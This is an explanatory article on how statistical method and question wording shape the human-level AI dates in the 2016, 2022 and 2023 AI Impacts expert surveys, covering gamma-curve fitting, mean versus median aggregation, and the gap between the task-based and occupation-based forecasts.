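# How method and question wording affect the human-level AI dates in the AI Impacts expert surveys

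## The three surveys and how their headline dates are computed

In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), machine learning researchers estimate when artificial intelligence will reach particular milestones. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the survey with academic collaborators in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Each edition's best-known result is the year by which the combined answers give a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. That year was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. It is calculated by turning each person's three answers into a curve, averaging the curves, and finding where the average crosses 50%, so it need not match any single respondent's answer.

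### The samples

Each survey went to researchers who had recently published at leading machine learning venues. For the first, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2018) contacted 1,634 people with papers at the 2015 NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML conferences. Of these, 352 (21%) responded in May and June 2016.

For the second edition, the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at the same two conferences in 2021. They were a random half of the authors, since another survey team took the other half. AI Impacts received 738 responses, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%.

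The 2023 survey was much larger. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the team wrote to 20,066 authors from six venues: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the Journal of Machine Learning Research. Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question. The team offered everyone $50 to take part, after a pilot in which offering payment drew substantially more responses.

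The headline dates are based on fewer people than these totals suggest, because each respondent saw only a random subset of the questions. In 2023, for instance, the main forecast of human-level AI used 1,714 answers.

### The two definitions and the two framings

The surveys define human-level AI in two ways. One is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In 2022 and 2023, respondents were also told to ignore any respect in which being human is itself an advantage, such as eligibility for a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption". A society that could automate everything but chose not to would therefore count as having reached HLMI. Respondents also had to assume that science continues without major negative disruption, so the HLMI dates don't account for, say, a war that halts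 research.

Grace and colleagues adapted this standard in 2016 from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who had asked about machines able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person. Their definition is stricter, so other things being equal, it should produce later dates.

The other definition, full automation of labor (FAOL), concerns jobs. The surveys count an occupation as fully automatable once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers", and FAOL arrives when this holds for every occupation. Here too the test is whether people could build such machines, even if no one uses them. Before dating FAOL, respondents gave dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. The instruction to assume that science continues without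 disruption did not precede these questions.

The published dates for the two events lie more than sixty years apart in every edition, even though the events are close to the same thing in theory. In the 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts (2022) put the occupation questions under the heading "HLMI via jobs". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the two later surveys, explains the reasoning. An occupation is naturally understood as a complex task or a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should already be able to do every job, or nearly so.

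Whichever definition they received, respondents gave three pairs, each made up of a year and a probability. The team obtained the pairs in two ways. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes splitting people in half, and the later editions did the same. Under the fixed-probabilities framing, a respondent says in how many years HLMI will be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. Under the fixed-years framing, a respondent says how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. For FAOL the last interval is 50 years. The mismatch began as a mistake in an earlier edition, and the team kept it so that the surveys would stay comparable. (The 2018 paper lists the intervals for 2016 as 10, 25 and 50 years, which does not fit that account.)

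### Cleaning the answers

Before fitting any curves, the team removes or corrects answers that can't be taken literally, mainly those in which the probability falls as the period gets longer. HLMI can't be less likely to exist within 20 years than within 10, because the longer period includes the shorter one. Someone who answers 50%, 30% and 20% for successively longer periods has probably read the question as asking how to divide 100% among three options.

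The same misreading can produce answers that look valid. For example, a reply of 20%, 30% and 50% rises as it should but also adds up to 100%. The team drops such a reply only if the same person gave descending probabilities for another question, reasoning that the misunderstanding probably carried over.

For 2023, Grace and colleagues report excluding 555 answers from 206 people for descending probabilities and 117 answers from 67 people under the rule about sums. The filters were applied to 17,793 responses covering every milestone in the survey, so about 3% were excluded for descending probabilities. For 2022, they report excluding 92 answers from 38 people for descending probabilities and 27 answers from 16 people under the rule about sums, out of 5,218 responses. They also excluded 568 incomplete answers in 2023 and 79 in 2022. The paper's list of exclusions gives 206 people with descending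 probabilities in 2023, but another passage gives 196.

When asked for a number of years, a few respondents entered a calendar year instead, such as 2033 when they meant 10. The team corrects this by treating any entry between 2000 and 3000 as a calendar year and subtracting the year of the survey. Without this correction, an answer of 2033 would place the milestone about two thousand years away.

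### From three answers to one year

The calculation needs a full curve for each person because the two framings yield different kinds of answer. One respondent gives a probability for 2043 and another gives the year at which the probability reaches 50%, and a percentage can't be averaged directly with a date. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis on the AI Impacts website, gives this as the more fundamental reason for fitting curves. His practical reason is that "within ten years" meant 2026 in the first survey and 2033 in the third, so comparing fixed-years answers across editions requires values for years that nobody was asked about.

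The curve in question is a cumulative distribution function, or CDF, which gives the probability that the event has happened by each point in time. The surveys use the CDF of the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves with two adjustable numbers:

$$F(t; k, \theta) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)} \int_0^{t/\theta} x^{k-1} e^{-x}\, dx$$

Here $t$ is the number of years after the survey, and $F$ is the probability that HLMI exists by then. The shape parameter $k$ determines whether the curve climbs immediately (small $k$) or stays low for a while first (large $k$). The scale parameter $\theta$, measured in years, stretches the curve along the time axis. The variable of integration is $x$, and $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes the curve level off at 1, or 100%. Every curve starts at zero on the date of the survey and never falls.

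For each respondent, the team picks the $k$ and $\theta$ that bring the curve as close as possible to the three answers. "Close" means the smallest sum of squared errors in probability:

$$L(k, \theta) = \sum_{j=1}^{3} \bigl(p_j - F(t_j; k, \theta)\bigr)^2$$

The pair $(t_j, p_j)$ is the respondent's $j$-th answer, a number of years and the probability that goes with it. The term in brackets is the vertical gap between that answer and the curve. Squaring the gaps stops those above the curve from cancelling out those below it.

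For example, a respondent might think HLMI is 10% likely within 5 years, 50% likely within 20 and 90% likely within 50, which Adamczewski reports as the median answers to the three fixed-probabilities questions in 2023. A gamma curve with $k = 1.5$ and $\theta = 16.9$ years fits these answers closely, giving 10%, 50% and 88% at those three points. Other people's answers fit less closely, because a curve with two parameters cannot generally pass through three points.

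Next comes the averaging. With $N$ respondents and a fitted curve $F_i$ for each of them, the aggregate forecast is

$$\bar{F}(t) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i(t)$$

For each year, the combined curve $\bar{F}$ gives the ordinary mean of the probabilities from every person's curve. People from both framings are averaged together. The headline date is the survey year plus the horizon $T_{50}$ at which $\bar{F}(T_{50}) = 0.5$. This horizon was 45 years in 2016, which gives 2061, and 24 years in 2023, which gives 2047. The 10% date comes from the point where the same curve reaches 0.1.

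The team averages respondents' probabilities for each year and then finds when that average reaches 50%, which can give a very different date from averaging the respondents' own 50% dates. Suppose a survey had three respondents, whose curves reach 50% after 8, 20 and 150 years. The mean of those horizons is 59 years. If the three curves stand at 90%, 50% and 4% after twenty years, however, their average is already 48%, and the aggregate forecast will reach 50% soon afterwards. The respondent with the very late date lowers the average probability in any given year, but only by one respondent's share.

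The 2018 paper also puts a 95% confidence band around the aggregate curve, calculated by resampling the respondents 10,000 times. The band shows how precisely the survey measured the average view, not how much respondents disagree. It narrowed in 2023 because the sample grew, with no sign that opinions had converged.

### The published dates

| Survey | HLMI answers | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL answers | FAOL, 50% |
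|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 | 2025 | 2061 | 97 | 2136 (also given as 2138) |
| 2022 | 461 | 2029 | 2060 | 202 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 | 774 | 2116 |

The 2016 answer counts are totals before cleaning, while the later ones include only valid answers. The 2016 FAOL date has two values because Grace and colleagues give 2136 in their text and 2138 in their table. The 2138 date matches the 122-year horizon in the body of the 2018 paper. The 2136 date matches the rounded 120 years in that paper's abstract and may have come from there.

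### What changed in the processing

All three surveys used the same fit-and-average method. In 2016 the researchers fitted a gamma CDF to each person's answers by least squares and averaged the results. The 2022 page describes an "equal mixture" of fitted gamma distributions, which is the same operation, and the 2023 page describes the mean of the fitted curves. Adamczewski, who later tried alternatives, confirms that every earlier analysis of the data worked this way. The thirteen-year fall between 2022 and 2023 therefore did not come from a change in this method.

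A smaller change was in how the team handled respondents who wrote "never" or "infinity" where the form asked for a number of years. For 2022, the team replaced these entries with the largest number of years that any other respondent had given. For 2023, it replaced them with 100,000,000 years. Grace and colleagues state that their results were insensitive to the value of this upper bound. That is plausible because the team averaged respondents' curves. A point so remote barely affects the height of a person's curve over the coming century, and in 2023 each curve had a weight of only 1 in 1,714. If the team had averaged years instead, the choice of replacement value would have determined the result. The 2022 rule should be about as harmless as the 2023 one, provided that the largest answer was itself very distant.

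The only documented revision of a headline date is to that of the 2022 survey. AI Impacts first reported a horizon of 36.6 years, rounded to 37, and a 50% date of 2059. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the later journal paper, compared the 2023 results with the older ones and gave the 2022 date as 2060. A footnote attributes the difference to small changes in the code and improvements in data cleaning. The 2023 survey's date was 2047, which is thirteen years earlier than the revised 2022 date and twelve years earlier than the original.

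## The same answers analysed with different statistics

The published dates come from fitting a gamma curve to each respondent's answers and taking the mean of the curves' probabilities. In his 2024 reanalysis of the 2023 survey, Adamczewski varied each step in turn and compared the results with the published forecast. Changing how the curves were fitted hardly moved the aggregate forecast. Its early and late parts moved considerably when he changed the averaging method, but the 50% date for HLMI stayed close to 2047.

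Adamczewski wrote new code because the earlier analyses relied on notebooks whose cells someone had to run by hand in an undocumented order. With the published settings, his code gives the same HLMI date as the paper, 2047, but gives 2110 for FAOL instead of 2116. He doesn't explain the six-year difference. The code is public in his repository *espai* (username tadamcz), and users can choose among five families of curve, three measures of fit and five ways of averaging.

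### Fitting the curves

A gamma curve generally can't match all three of a respondent's answers, so it can badly distort one of them. Suppose someone thinks HLMI is 10% likely within 10 years, 50% likely within 20 and 90% likely within 100. The gamma curve through the first two answers has $k = 4.5$ and $\theta = 4.8$ years, and it reaches 90% after about 35 years. By year 100 it is above 99.99%, compared with the respondent's 90%.

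Least squares would still give essentially this curve, because missing the third answer by ten percentage points adds only $0.1^2 = 0.01$ to the sum of squared errors. A gamma curve that came close to the third answer would add more than that by missing the other two.

Adamczewski found the same thing in the real data. He ranked the fits to the fixed-probabilities answers and plotted nine examples from the worse half. The fit in the middle of the ranking was acceptable. In roughly the worst 15%, the curve could match two answers and badly miss the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent gave HLMI or another milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. The difference is ten percentage points, but the odds rise from 9 to 1 to several thousand to 1, which he calculates as a 777-fold change.

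He blames the squared-error measure, which counts a gap of five percentage points the same wherever it falls. Going from 50% to 55% raises the odds by about a fifth, while going from 94% to 99% raises them about sixfold. He recommends log loss instead:

$$L_{\log}(k, \theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{3} \bigl[\,p_j \ln F(t_j; k, \theta) + (1 - p_j) \ln\bigl(1 - F(t_j; k, \theta)\bigr)\bigr]$$

The symbols mean the same as in the squared-error formula. Each term is smallest when the curve's probability equals the respondent's. If the respondent's probability is strictly between 0% and 100%, the term grows without limit as the curve approaches either extreme. Adamczewski motivates the formula by treating each answer as a distribution over two outcomes, either the milestone has arrived by the year in question or it hasn't. Log loss then differs only by a constant from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a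 standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

Squared error and log loss differ greatly for probabilities near 0% or 100%. A curve that gives 60% where the respondent said 50% has almost the same squared error, about 0.01, as one that gives 99.98% where the respondent said 90%. Under log loss, measured from the best possible score for each answer, the second curve's penalty is more than 25 times the first's.

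Fitting with log loss gives a better gamma curve, but a gamma curve can't match every set of three answers exactly. Adamczewski therefore used what he calls flexible distributions, which are smooth curves interpolated through all three answers. Their shape between and beyond the answers is still an assumption, as with any curve. The construction is proprietary, and the code obtains the curves from a paid service called MakeDistribution. He has published the fitted curves, so others can check or redo the averaging, but they can't rebuild the curves from a public description of the method.

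Neither change made much difference to the aggregate forecast. He also tried the Weibull distribution, another standard two-parameter family, and the generalised gamma, which has three parameters. In his trials, even the generalised gamma couldn't match every set of three answers. He fitted each family with both squared error and log loss, and again the aggregate barely changed.

The small effect of the bad fits is a little surprising, since their errors follow a pattern and might be expected to add up. Adamczewski suggests that the effect is small because most fits were acceptable, but says he doesn't fully understand it. Several sets of errors leaned in one direction, although in most of those sets about 80% of the errors were quite close to zero. Averaging probabilities probably also limits the effect. Replacing one person's 90% with 99.98% multiplies the odds by hundreds, but it raises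 their curve by only about ten percentage points at that date, and they are one of 1,714 people.

He is highly confident that the flexible curves are an improvement, but thinks they have minimal effect on the numbers. The better fit matters most for looking at individual forecasts.

### Averaging the curves

Once every respondent has a curve, an analyst can fix a year and combine the probabilities, or fix a probability and combine the years at which people reach it. Either way, the analyst can take a mean, a median or something else.

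An invented example with three respondents shows how much the choice can matter. Anna, Ben and Carla give these probabilities that HLMI will exist by an early year and by a later one:

| | Anna | Ben | Carla | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early year | 5% | 10% | 90% | 35% | 10% | 27% |
| Later year | 30% | 95% | 99% | 75% | 95% | 90% |

Carla's 90% pulls the mean well above the other two answers in the early year, and Anna's 30% pulls it well below the other two in the later year. The median is Ben's answer in both years. If Carla had said 11% in the early year, the median would still be 10%, but the mean would fall to about 9%.

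The geometric mean of odds works with odds, $p/(1-p)$, in place of probabilities. The analyst multiplies the $N$ respondents' odds together, takes the $N$th root and converts the result back to a probability. For the early year this gives

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{19} \times \tfrac{1}{9} \times \tfrac{9}{1}\right)^{1/3} \approx 0.375, \qquad \frac{0.375}{1 + 0.375} \approx 27\%$$

An advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that it registers differences between extreme forecasts. Adamczewski points out that the ordinary mean of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and that of 0.1% and 10% is 5.05%, which is almost the same even though one of the forecasts is ten times lower. The geometric mean of odds falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%. This sensitivity is desirable if the person who said 0.1% had good reason to, but not if they were just overconfident.

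The method fails on the survey data because many respondents answered 0% or 100%. If Anna had said 0% in the early year, her odds would be zero, and so would the product and the combined forecast, whatever Ben and Carla thought. One answer of 100% forces the result to 100% in the same way, and if both occur the result is undefined. In almost any year, many of the fitted curves also come so close to 0% or 100% that a computer can't tell the difference. Computers store numbers near zero more precisely than numbers near one, so a very high probability gets rounded to 100% when an equally extreme low one doesn't get rounded to 0%, which biases the combined forecast upward.

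One fix is to winsorise the data, which means replacing any probability beyond a chosen limit with the limit itself. For example, everything below 1% becomes 1% and everything above 99% becomes 99%. The result depends heavily on the limits, which Adamczewski considers too subjective for a headline figure. He did use winsorising to interpret the published method, and found that for both HLMI and FAOL, the ordinary mean of probabilities gives roughly the same forecast as the geometric mean of odds with limits at about 10% and 90%. He finds those limits extreme because the survey itself asked half the respondents for their 10% and 90% dates.

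The mean of years fails for a simpler reason. A forecast date can't be earlier than the survey, but it can be as late as anyone likes, so a few remote dates dominate the average. The raw fixed-probabilities answers for HLMI in 2023 show how badly:

| Probability of HLMI | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 41 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 1,310 years |
| 90% | 50 years | about 457,000 years |

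The last mean comes almost entirely from the 100,000,000 years substituted for "never". Grace and colleagues report 875 HLMI answers under this framing, and four such entries are enough to produce a mean of 457,000 years. A geometric mean of years would reduce the influence of very distant dates, but Adamczewski found that it had numerical and conceptual problems like those of the geometric mean of odds.

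That left him with the mean of probabilities and the median. He doesn't have to specify whether he takes the median of probabilities or of years, because both give the same curve. He suspected that this was a theorem but hadn't written out a proof. The argument is short. Let $T_i(p)$ be the number of years until person $i$'s curve reaches probability $p$. Because the curve always rises,

$$F_i(t) \ge p \quad \text{exactly when} \quad T_i(p) \le t$$

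So at least half the respondents give a probability of $p$ or more at time $t$ exactly when at least half of them reach $p$ by time $t$. The median probability therefore gets to $p$ at the median of the respondents' own dates. (With an even number of people the two can differ slightly, since the median is then usually the midpoint between two middle values.)

The three respondents from the earlier example have curves that reach 50% after 8, 20 and 150 years, so their median date is 20 years. Their probabilities after 20 years are 90%, 50% and 4%, with a median of 50%. The median date is therefore also the date when the median probability reaches 50%, a match that doesn't generally hold for means.

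### What the median does to the 2023 forecast

Adamczewski found that for HLMI, FAOL and each of the four occupations, the median probability is lower than the mean in the early years and higher in the later years. The median therefore gives later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones. This makes the median curve steeper, which implies more confidence about when the milestone will arrive.

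The reason is the same as in the invented example. For an early year, most respondents give low probabilities and a minority give high ones, which raises the mean. The raw fixed-years answers for HLMI show this without any fitted curves. The mean probability of HLMI was 18.3% within 10 years and 34.7% within 20 years, while the medians were 10% and 30%. For a date far enough ahead, most respondents are nearly certain that HLMI will exist, and the remaining sceptics lower the mean. Under the published method, the aggregate forecast for HLMI rises from 20% in 2031 to 50% in 2047, but doesn't reach 80% until 2110. The median reaches 20% later and 80% sooner.

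The mean and median curves for HLMI cross near the 50% mark. Adamczewski reports that his preferred settings, which combine the median with the flexible curves, give "very similar results for the median year", meaning the 50% date. His headline date of 2073 is much later than the survey's 2047 because he also pools the HLMI and FAOL answers, which is a separate decision about the questions. The choice between mean and median affects the survey's 10% date for HLMI, 2027, far more than the 50% date, because the 10% date is partly due to the minority who gave high probabilities to early years.

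The FAOL answers are more divided than the HLMI answers. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of respondents give very low probabilities and a few give high ones. For 2080 and 2100, there are two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. For 2200, the median is above the mean. For 2500, most respondents regard FAOL as nearly certain, but enough give lower probabilities to keep the mean well below the median. The HLMI answers also shift from low to high probabilities over time, but they don't split strongly into two groups for any year.

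When nearly half the sample is close to 0% and nearly half is close to 100%, a few people changing their minds can move the median a long way, while the mean moves only in proportion to their number. Neither figure describes a typical respondent, since few people hold a view in the middle.

No statistical argument decides between the mean and the median here. The mean takes into account how far each person is from the rest, which is useful if the minority might be right and harmful if its members misread the question or are overconfident. The median protects against those errors by ignoring how extreme the outlying views are. Adamczewski calls the mean "a reasonable option" and says he chose the median only because it gives the same answer in both directions. He rates the numerical impact of the change as high, but his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low". The reanalysis therefore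 doesn't show that the published averaging was a mistake.

AI Impacts, in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2024), welcomed the work as introducing several improvements, and plans to use the new code for later editions. Grace and colleagues kept the gamma fit and the mean of probabilities in the journal version of their paper, published in October 2025. That month, Katja Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the group had run a fourth edition in 2024 and that its results were coming soon.

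### Confidence intervals and the spread of opinion

The narrow 95% confidence band in the published charts shows only how precisely the average is estimated, but readers can easily mistake it for the range of expert opinion.

With a sample this large, the band has to be narrow however much people disagree. Probabilities lie between 0% and 100%, so their standard deviation can't exceed 50 percentage points. Dividing by the square root of the sample size gives the largest possible standard error of the mean:

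$$\frac{50}{\sqrt{1714}} \approx 1.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the average. For HLMI, that is at most about 2.4 points each way in 2023 and 4.6 points for the 461 answers of 2022. The 2023 interval would have stayed within 2.4 points each way even if half the researchers had said 0% and the other half 100%. A narrow interval therefore doesn't show that the researchers agreed, or whether the people who replied differ from those who didn't.

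Grace and colleagues draw another kind of interval in their chart of milestones, using bars that run from the year when the aggregate forecast reaches 25% to the year when it reaches 75%. These bars combine each respondent's uncertainty with the disagreement between respondents. A long bar could mean that everyone was unsure, or that respondents were each confident about very different dates.

The raw answers varied widely. When asked how likely HLMI was within 20 years, 15% of respondents said 4% or less and another 15% said 75% or more. For 40 years, 15% said 10% or less and another 15% said 95% or more. They all answered the same question under the fixed-years framing, so differences in wording can't explain the range.

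To show this, Adamczewski replaced the confidence band with a shaded area containing the middle half of the individual curves. He chose half because wider bands were not very informative. A band with 95% of the curves would cover almost the entire chart.

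## Randomised question wordings and how they are combined

Statistical choices barely change the 50% date for HLMI, but the wording of the question changes it by decades. The team can measure this effect because it assigned the wordings at random. Groups that saw different wordings should hold the same views on average, apart from chance, so a large difference between their answers must come from the wording.

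### Asking for years or for probabilities

In 2023, half the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities and half gave probabilities for fixed years, and each person kept the same framing throughout the survey. Grace and colleagues report that the aggregate forecast for HLMI reaches 50% after 17 years (2040) under the fixed-probabilities framing and after 34 years (2057) under the fixed-years framing. The published 24-year horizon falls between the two because it combines both groups.

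The raw answers, before any curve is fitted, differ by the same factor. People who gave years had median answers of 5 years for a 10% chance of HLMI and 20 years for a 50% chance. People who gave probabilities had median answers of 10% within 10 years and 50% within 40 years, so both horizons were twice as long. Their mean answers were 34.7% for 20 years and 54.6% for 40 years. A straight line between those two points crosses 50% at about 35 years, which is consistent with the published 34 years.

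The two framings ask about the same thing. Someone who thinks HLMI is 50% likely within 20 years should answer "20" when asked how many years until it is 50% likely, and "50%" when asked how likely it is within 20 years. In the 2018 paper, Grace and colleagues say the framings are logically equivalent, except that they pick out different points on a person's probability curve, but that respondents don't treat them as equivalent.

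Chance can't explain the difference. The fixed-probabilities group gave 875 usable HLMI answers and the fixed-years group gave 837. For groups of that size, the standard error of the difference between two mean probabilities is at most 2.4 percentage points. At 24 years, where the combined forecast is 50%, the fixed-years group's raw mean is about 40%, so the fixed-probabilities group must be at about 60%. The gap is roughly eight times the largest possible standard error.

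Grace and colleagues also saw the effect in all their 2016 prediction questions, not just those on HLMI, and in their pilot studies. When they controlled for gender, citations, seniority and region of undergraduate study in a regression on the 2016 HLMI answers, the fixed-probabilities framing shortened a respondent's median horizon by about 29% (p = 0.044). Adamczewski gives an example from the 2023 questions on retail salespeople. The median respondent under the fixed-years framing thought the job had a 50% chance of being automatable by 2043. Under the fixed-probabilities framing, about 85% of respondents put the year for a 50% chance at 2043 or earlier.

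Neither paper explains why asking for probabilities produces later dates. The 2018 paper cites forecasting research that had found differences between the same two framings but had not clearly shown which was more accurate, so the team averaged over both. Averaging is reasonable given that uncertainty, but it makes the headline date depend on how many people receive each framing. If everyone had received the fixed-years questions, the 2023 headline date would have been about 2057, even with the same underlying beliefs.

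The framing also matters when comparing these results with other surveys. Most earlier surveys of human-level AI used fixed probabilities, so a like-for-like comparison uses only the half of respondents who were given that framing. For 2016, AI Impacts gives their median answer as 2057, compared with the published 2061.

### Asking about tasks or occupations

The choice between HLMI and FAOL makes a much larger difference. In 2023 the 50% date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, or 24 years away compared with 93. The team again decided at random who received which question, with more people receiving HLMI. Adamczewski's tables of raw answers show that the gap is there before any processing:

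| Median answer in 2023 | HLMI (tasks) | FAOL (occupations) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until 10% likely | 5 | 40 |
| Years until 50% likely | 20 | 70 |
| Years until 90% likely | 50 | 100 |
| Probability within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Probability within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Probability within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Probability within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

The median probability of FAOL within 50 years was far lower than that of HLMI within 40 years. The two framing effects also add up. Under one combination of wordings, researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2043, while under another, researchers from the same population gave FAOL a 10% chance by 2073.

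The exact FAOL date is less certain than the HLMI date. Under the fixed-years framing, nobody gave a probability for any date beyond 2073, and the mean answer for that year was only about 25%. The date when this group's average reaches 50% therefore depends on how the fitted curves continue after the last answer. For HLMI, the mean answer passes 50% within the question's 40-year range. The raw medians clearly show that the gap between the two dates is large, but the 69-year figure depends partly on extrapolation.

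If HLMI implies FAOL, then FAOL should be at least as probable as HLMI by any given year, but the respondents as a group gave FAOL a much lower probability.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for this. Respondents may not see the two events as so closely connected. A researcher might read "task" as something short and self-contained, like a test problem, and think of a surgeon's job as more than a list of such tasks. The definition of HLMI doesn't support this narrow reading, since performing a whole operation is also a task, but respondents may have used it anyway.

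The instruction to assume undisrupted science, which came only with the HLMI question, may also explain some of the gap. People answering about FAOL could allow for wars or other disasters that would delay research, which would lower their probabilities. This probably can't explain most of the gap. Under the fixed-years framing, the mean probability within 20 years was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL. If the events are the same, the instruction is the only difference, and people's views on disruption are unrelated to their views on AI, then the probability of FAOL should be at least 34.7% multiplied by the chance of no disruption. A probability of 12.3% would then require the chance of no disruption to be at most about 35%, so researchers would have to think a major disruption to science within 20 years is at least about 65% likely.

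The order of the questions may matter more. Before the FAOL question, respondents had already estimated when four specific occupations would be automated, along with one they chose themselves as likely to be among the last. In 2023 the most common choices were computing and mathematical jobs (91 answers), followed by jobs in the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). Someone who has just given a late date for the hardest job they can think of can't consistently give an earlier one for all jobs. Respondents to the HLMI question weren't first asked to think of difficult cases. AI Impacts noticed the pattern in 2016, writing that asking about specific jobs "massively changes HLMI forecasts".

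The survey can't separate these explanations. The fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions differ in one respect, so random assignment identifies what causes their answers to differ. But the HLMI and FAOL questions differ in their definitions, in the instruction about science and in the questions that come before them, so random assignment shows that the combined effect is large but not how much each difference contributes. The team could test this by asking some people about FAOL without first asking about occupations, or by asking others about HLMI after the occupation questions.

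In a third set of questions, the team asked researchers how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Extending each person's rate of progress in a straight line gave a median of 19 years to human level, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This is weak support for the earlier date. Grace and colleagues point out that there is no clear relationship between the share of research areas at human level and the ability of machines to do every task. They also expect the straight-line method to overestimate the time remaining, since most respondents said progress in their area had sped up.

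### One headline date or two

Grace and colleagues publish separate dates for HLMI and FAOL. Adamczewski instead pools the answers to both questions and makes one estimate from them. He treats the questions as two wordings of a single question about when it will be feasible to automate "all tasks or occupations". Because HLMI had more than twice as many answers, he resamples the FAOL answers, drawing some more than once, until the two questions have equal weight.

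| Forecast from the 2023 answers | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, published method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, published method in Adamczewski's code | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Pooled, with medians and flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The pooled 50% date is 26 years later than the published HLMI date, mainly because of the added FAOL answers. Switching from the mean to the median leaves the 50% date for HLMI almost unchanged. The 20% date moves from 2031 to 2048 because the median and the FAOL answers both lower the early probabilities, but the table doesn't show how much each contributes. The 80% date moves slightly earlier, even though the FAOL forecast doesn't reach 80% until 2843. Adding later answers can't make the date earlier, so this change must come from using the median.

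Without resampling, FAOL would make up 31% of the answers instead of half, so the pooled 50% date would be closer to 2047. Equal weight is a natural choice if the questions measure the same thing equally well, but nothing in the data establishes that they do.

Adamczewski argues for pooling mainly because of how people use the results. He thinks one number will spread furthest whatever the researchers do, and that publishing two lets readers choose the one that fits what they already believe. He checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2024 preprint. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, of which six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

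This is a small sample, and Google Scholar's ranking isn't random. Still, if authors who gave one date were equally likely to choose either, the chance of all six choosing HLMI would be 1 in 64. The abstract of the preprint by Grace and colleagues contains both dates, so the authors who left out FAOL could have seen it there. The check doesn't show why they left it out. They may have preferred the earlier date or found HLMI closer to the usual idea of human-level AI.

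The published forecasts already average the answers to the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions, even though those answers differ greatly. He also argues that anyone who objects to combining answers that depend on wording should therefore object to the 2047 date.

That comparison is only partly fair. Answers to the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions are points on the same curve, under the same definition and assumptions. The HLMI question is conditional on science continuing undisturbed, while the FAOL question has no such condition. A date pooled from HLMI and FAOL answers therefore mixes conditional and unconditional forecasts, and no respondent answered a question that corresponds to it. Reporting the results separately also shows the contradiction between the two answers, which helps readers decide how far to trust either.

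Adamczewski has "moderate" confidence that pooling is an improvement, and he wants the separate results to remain available. He also advises against quoting the 50% date alone. His suggested summary omits that date, 2073, and says that the median expert thinks full automation is 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. His longer version adds that the middle half of the pooled curves range from 1% to 60% for 2048. Some of that spread comes from the difference between the questions, so it overstates how much the researchers would disagree if they all answered the same one.

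The title of an Effective Altruism Forum post about the reanalysis, *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, can also be misread. The pooled 50% date is later than the one most papers cite, but it comes from the same researchers' answers that produced the 2047 date.

AI Impacts has not adopted the pooled estimate in its publications on the 2023 survey. The journal version of the paper, published ten months after the reanalysis, still gives both dates in its abstract. In its October 2025 FAQ, AI Impacts doesn't discuss pooling HLMI with FAOL, but it lists inconsistency across wordings among the survey's most serious limitations. It says it keeps every framing in each edition because earlier results proved sensitive to them, and it describes using several framings as a way to mitigate the problem. The team averages answers across the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities wordings,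 but for HLMI and FAOL it only reports the disagreement.

On a more sceptical reading, researchers have no settled opinion for the surveys to measure. Adamczewski acknowledges that "purists" might call expert opinion on the subject "undefined or unstable", but considers this a rather philosophical point and thinks useful results require some aggregation. Grace and colleagues write that if seemingly unimportant differences in wording produce large changes in the answers, even the aggregate answer to any one question is probably not an accurate guide.

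The instability affects some subjects in the survey more than others. In 2023 the team asked about human extinction or similarly bad outcomes from AI in four ways, and the medians were all 5% or 10%. Those four questions were more alike than the HLMI and FAOL questions are, so the comparison isn't exact. But the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities versions of the HLMI question are even more alike, since they share a definition, and they give horizons that differ by a factor of two.

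## Comparing the surveys with the method held fixed

Answers that depend on the wording can still show a change of opinion if the wording stays the same. If the HLMI question always draws dates that are twenty years too early, subtracting one survey's date from another's removes the error. AI Impacts reports asking the same questions in every edition, apart from small edits to some task descriptions and some new questions. The team also combined the answers the same way each time. The remaining explanations for a difference between editions are a change in opinion, chance, and a change in who answered.

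The published dates become horizons when the year of the survey is subtracted:

| Years from the survey | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| HLMI, 50% | 45 | 38 | 24 |
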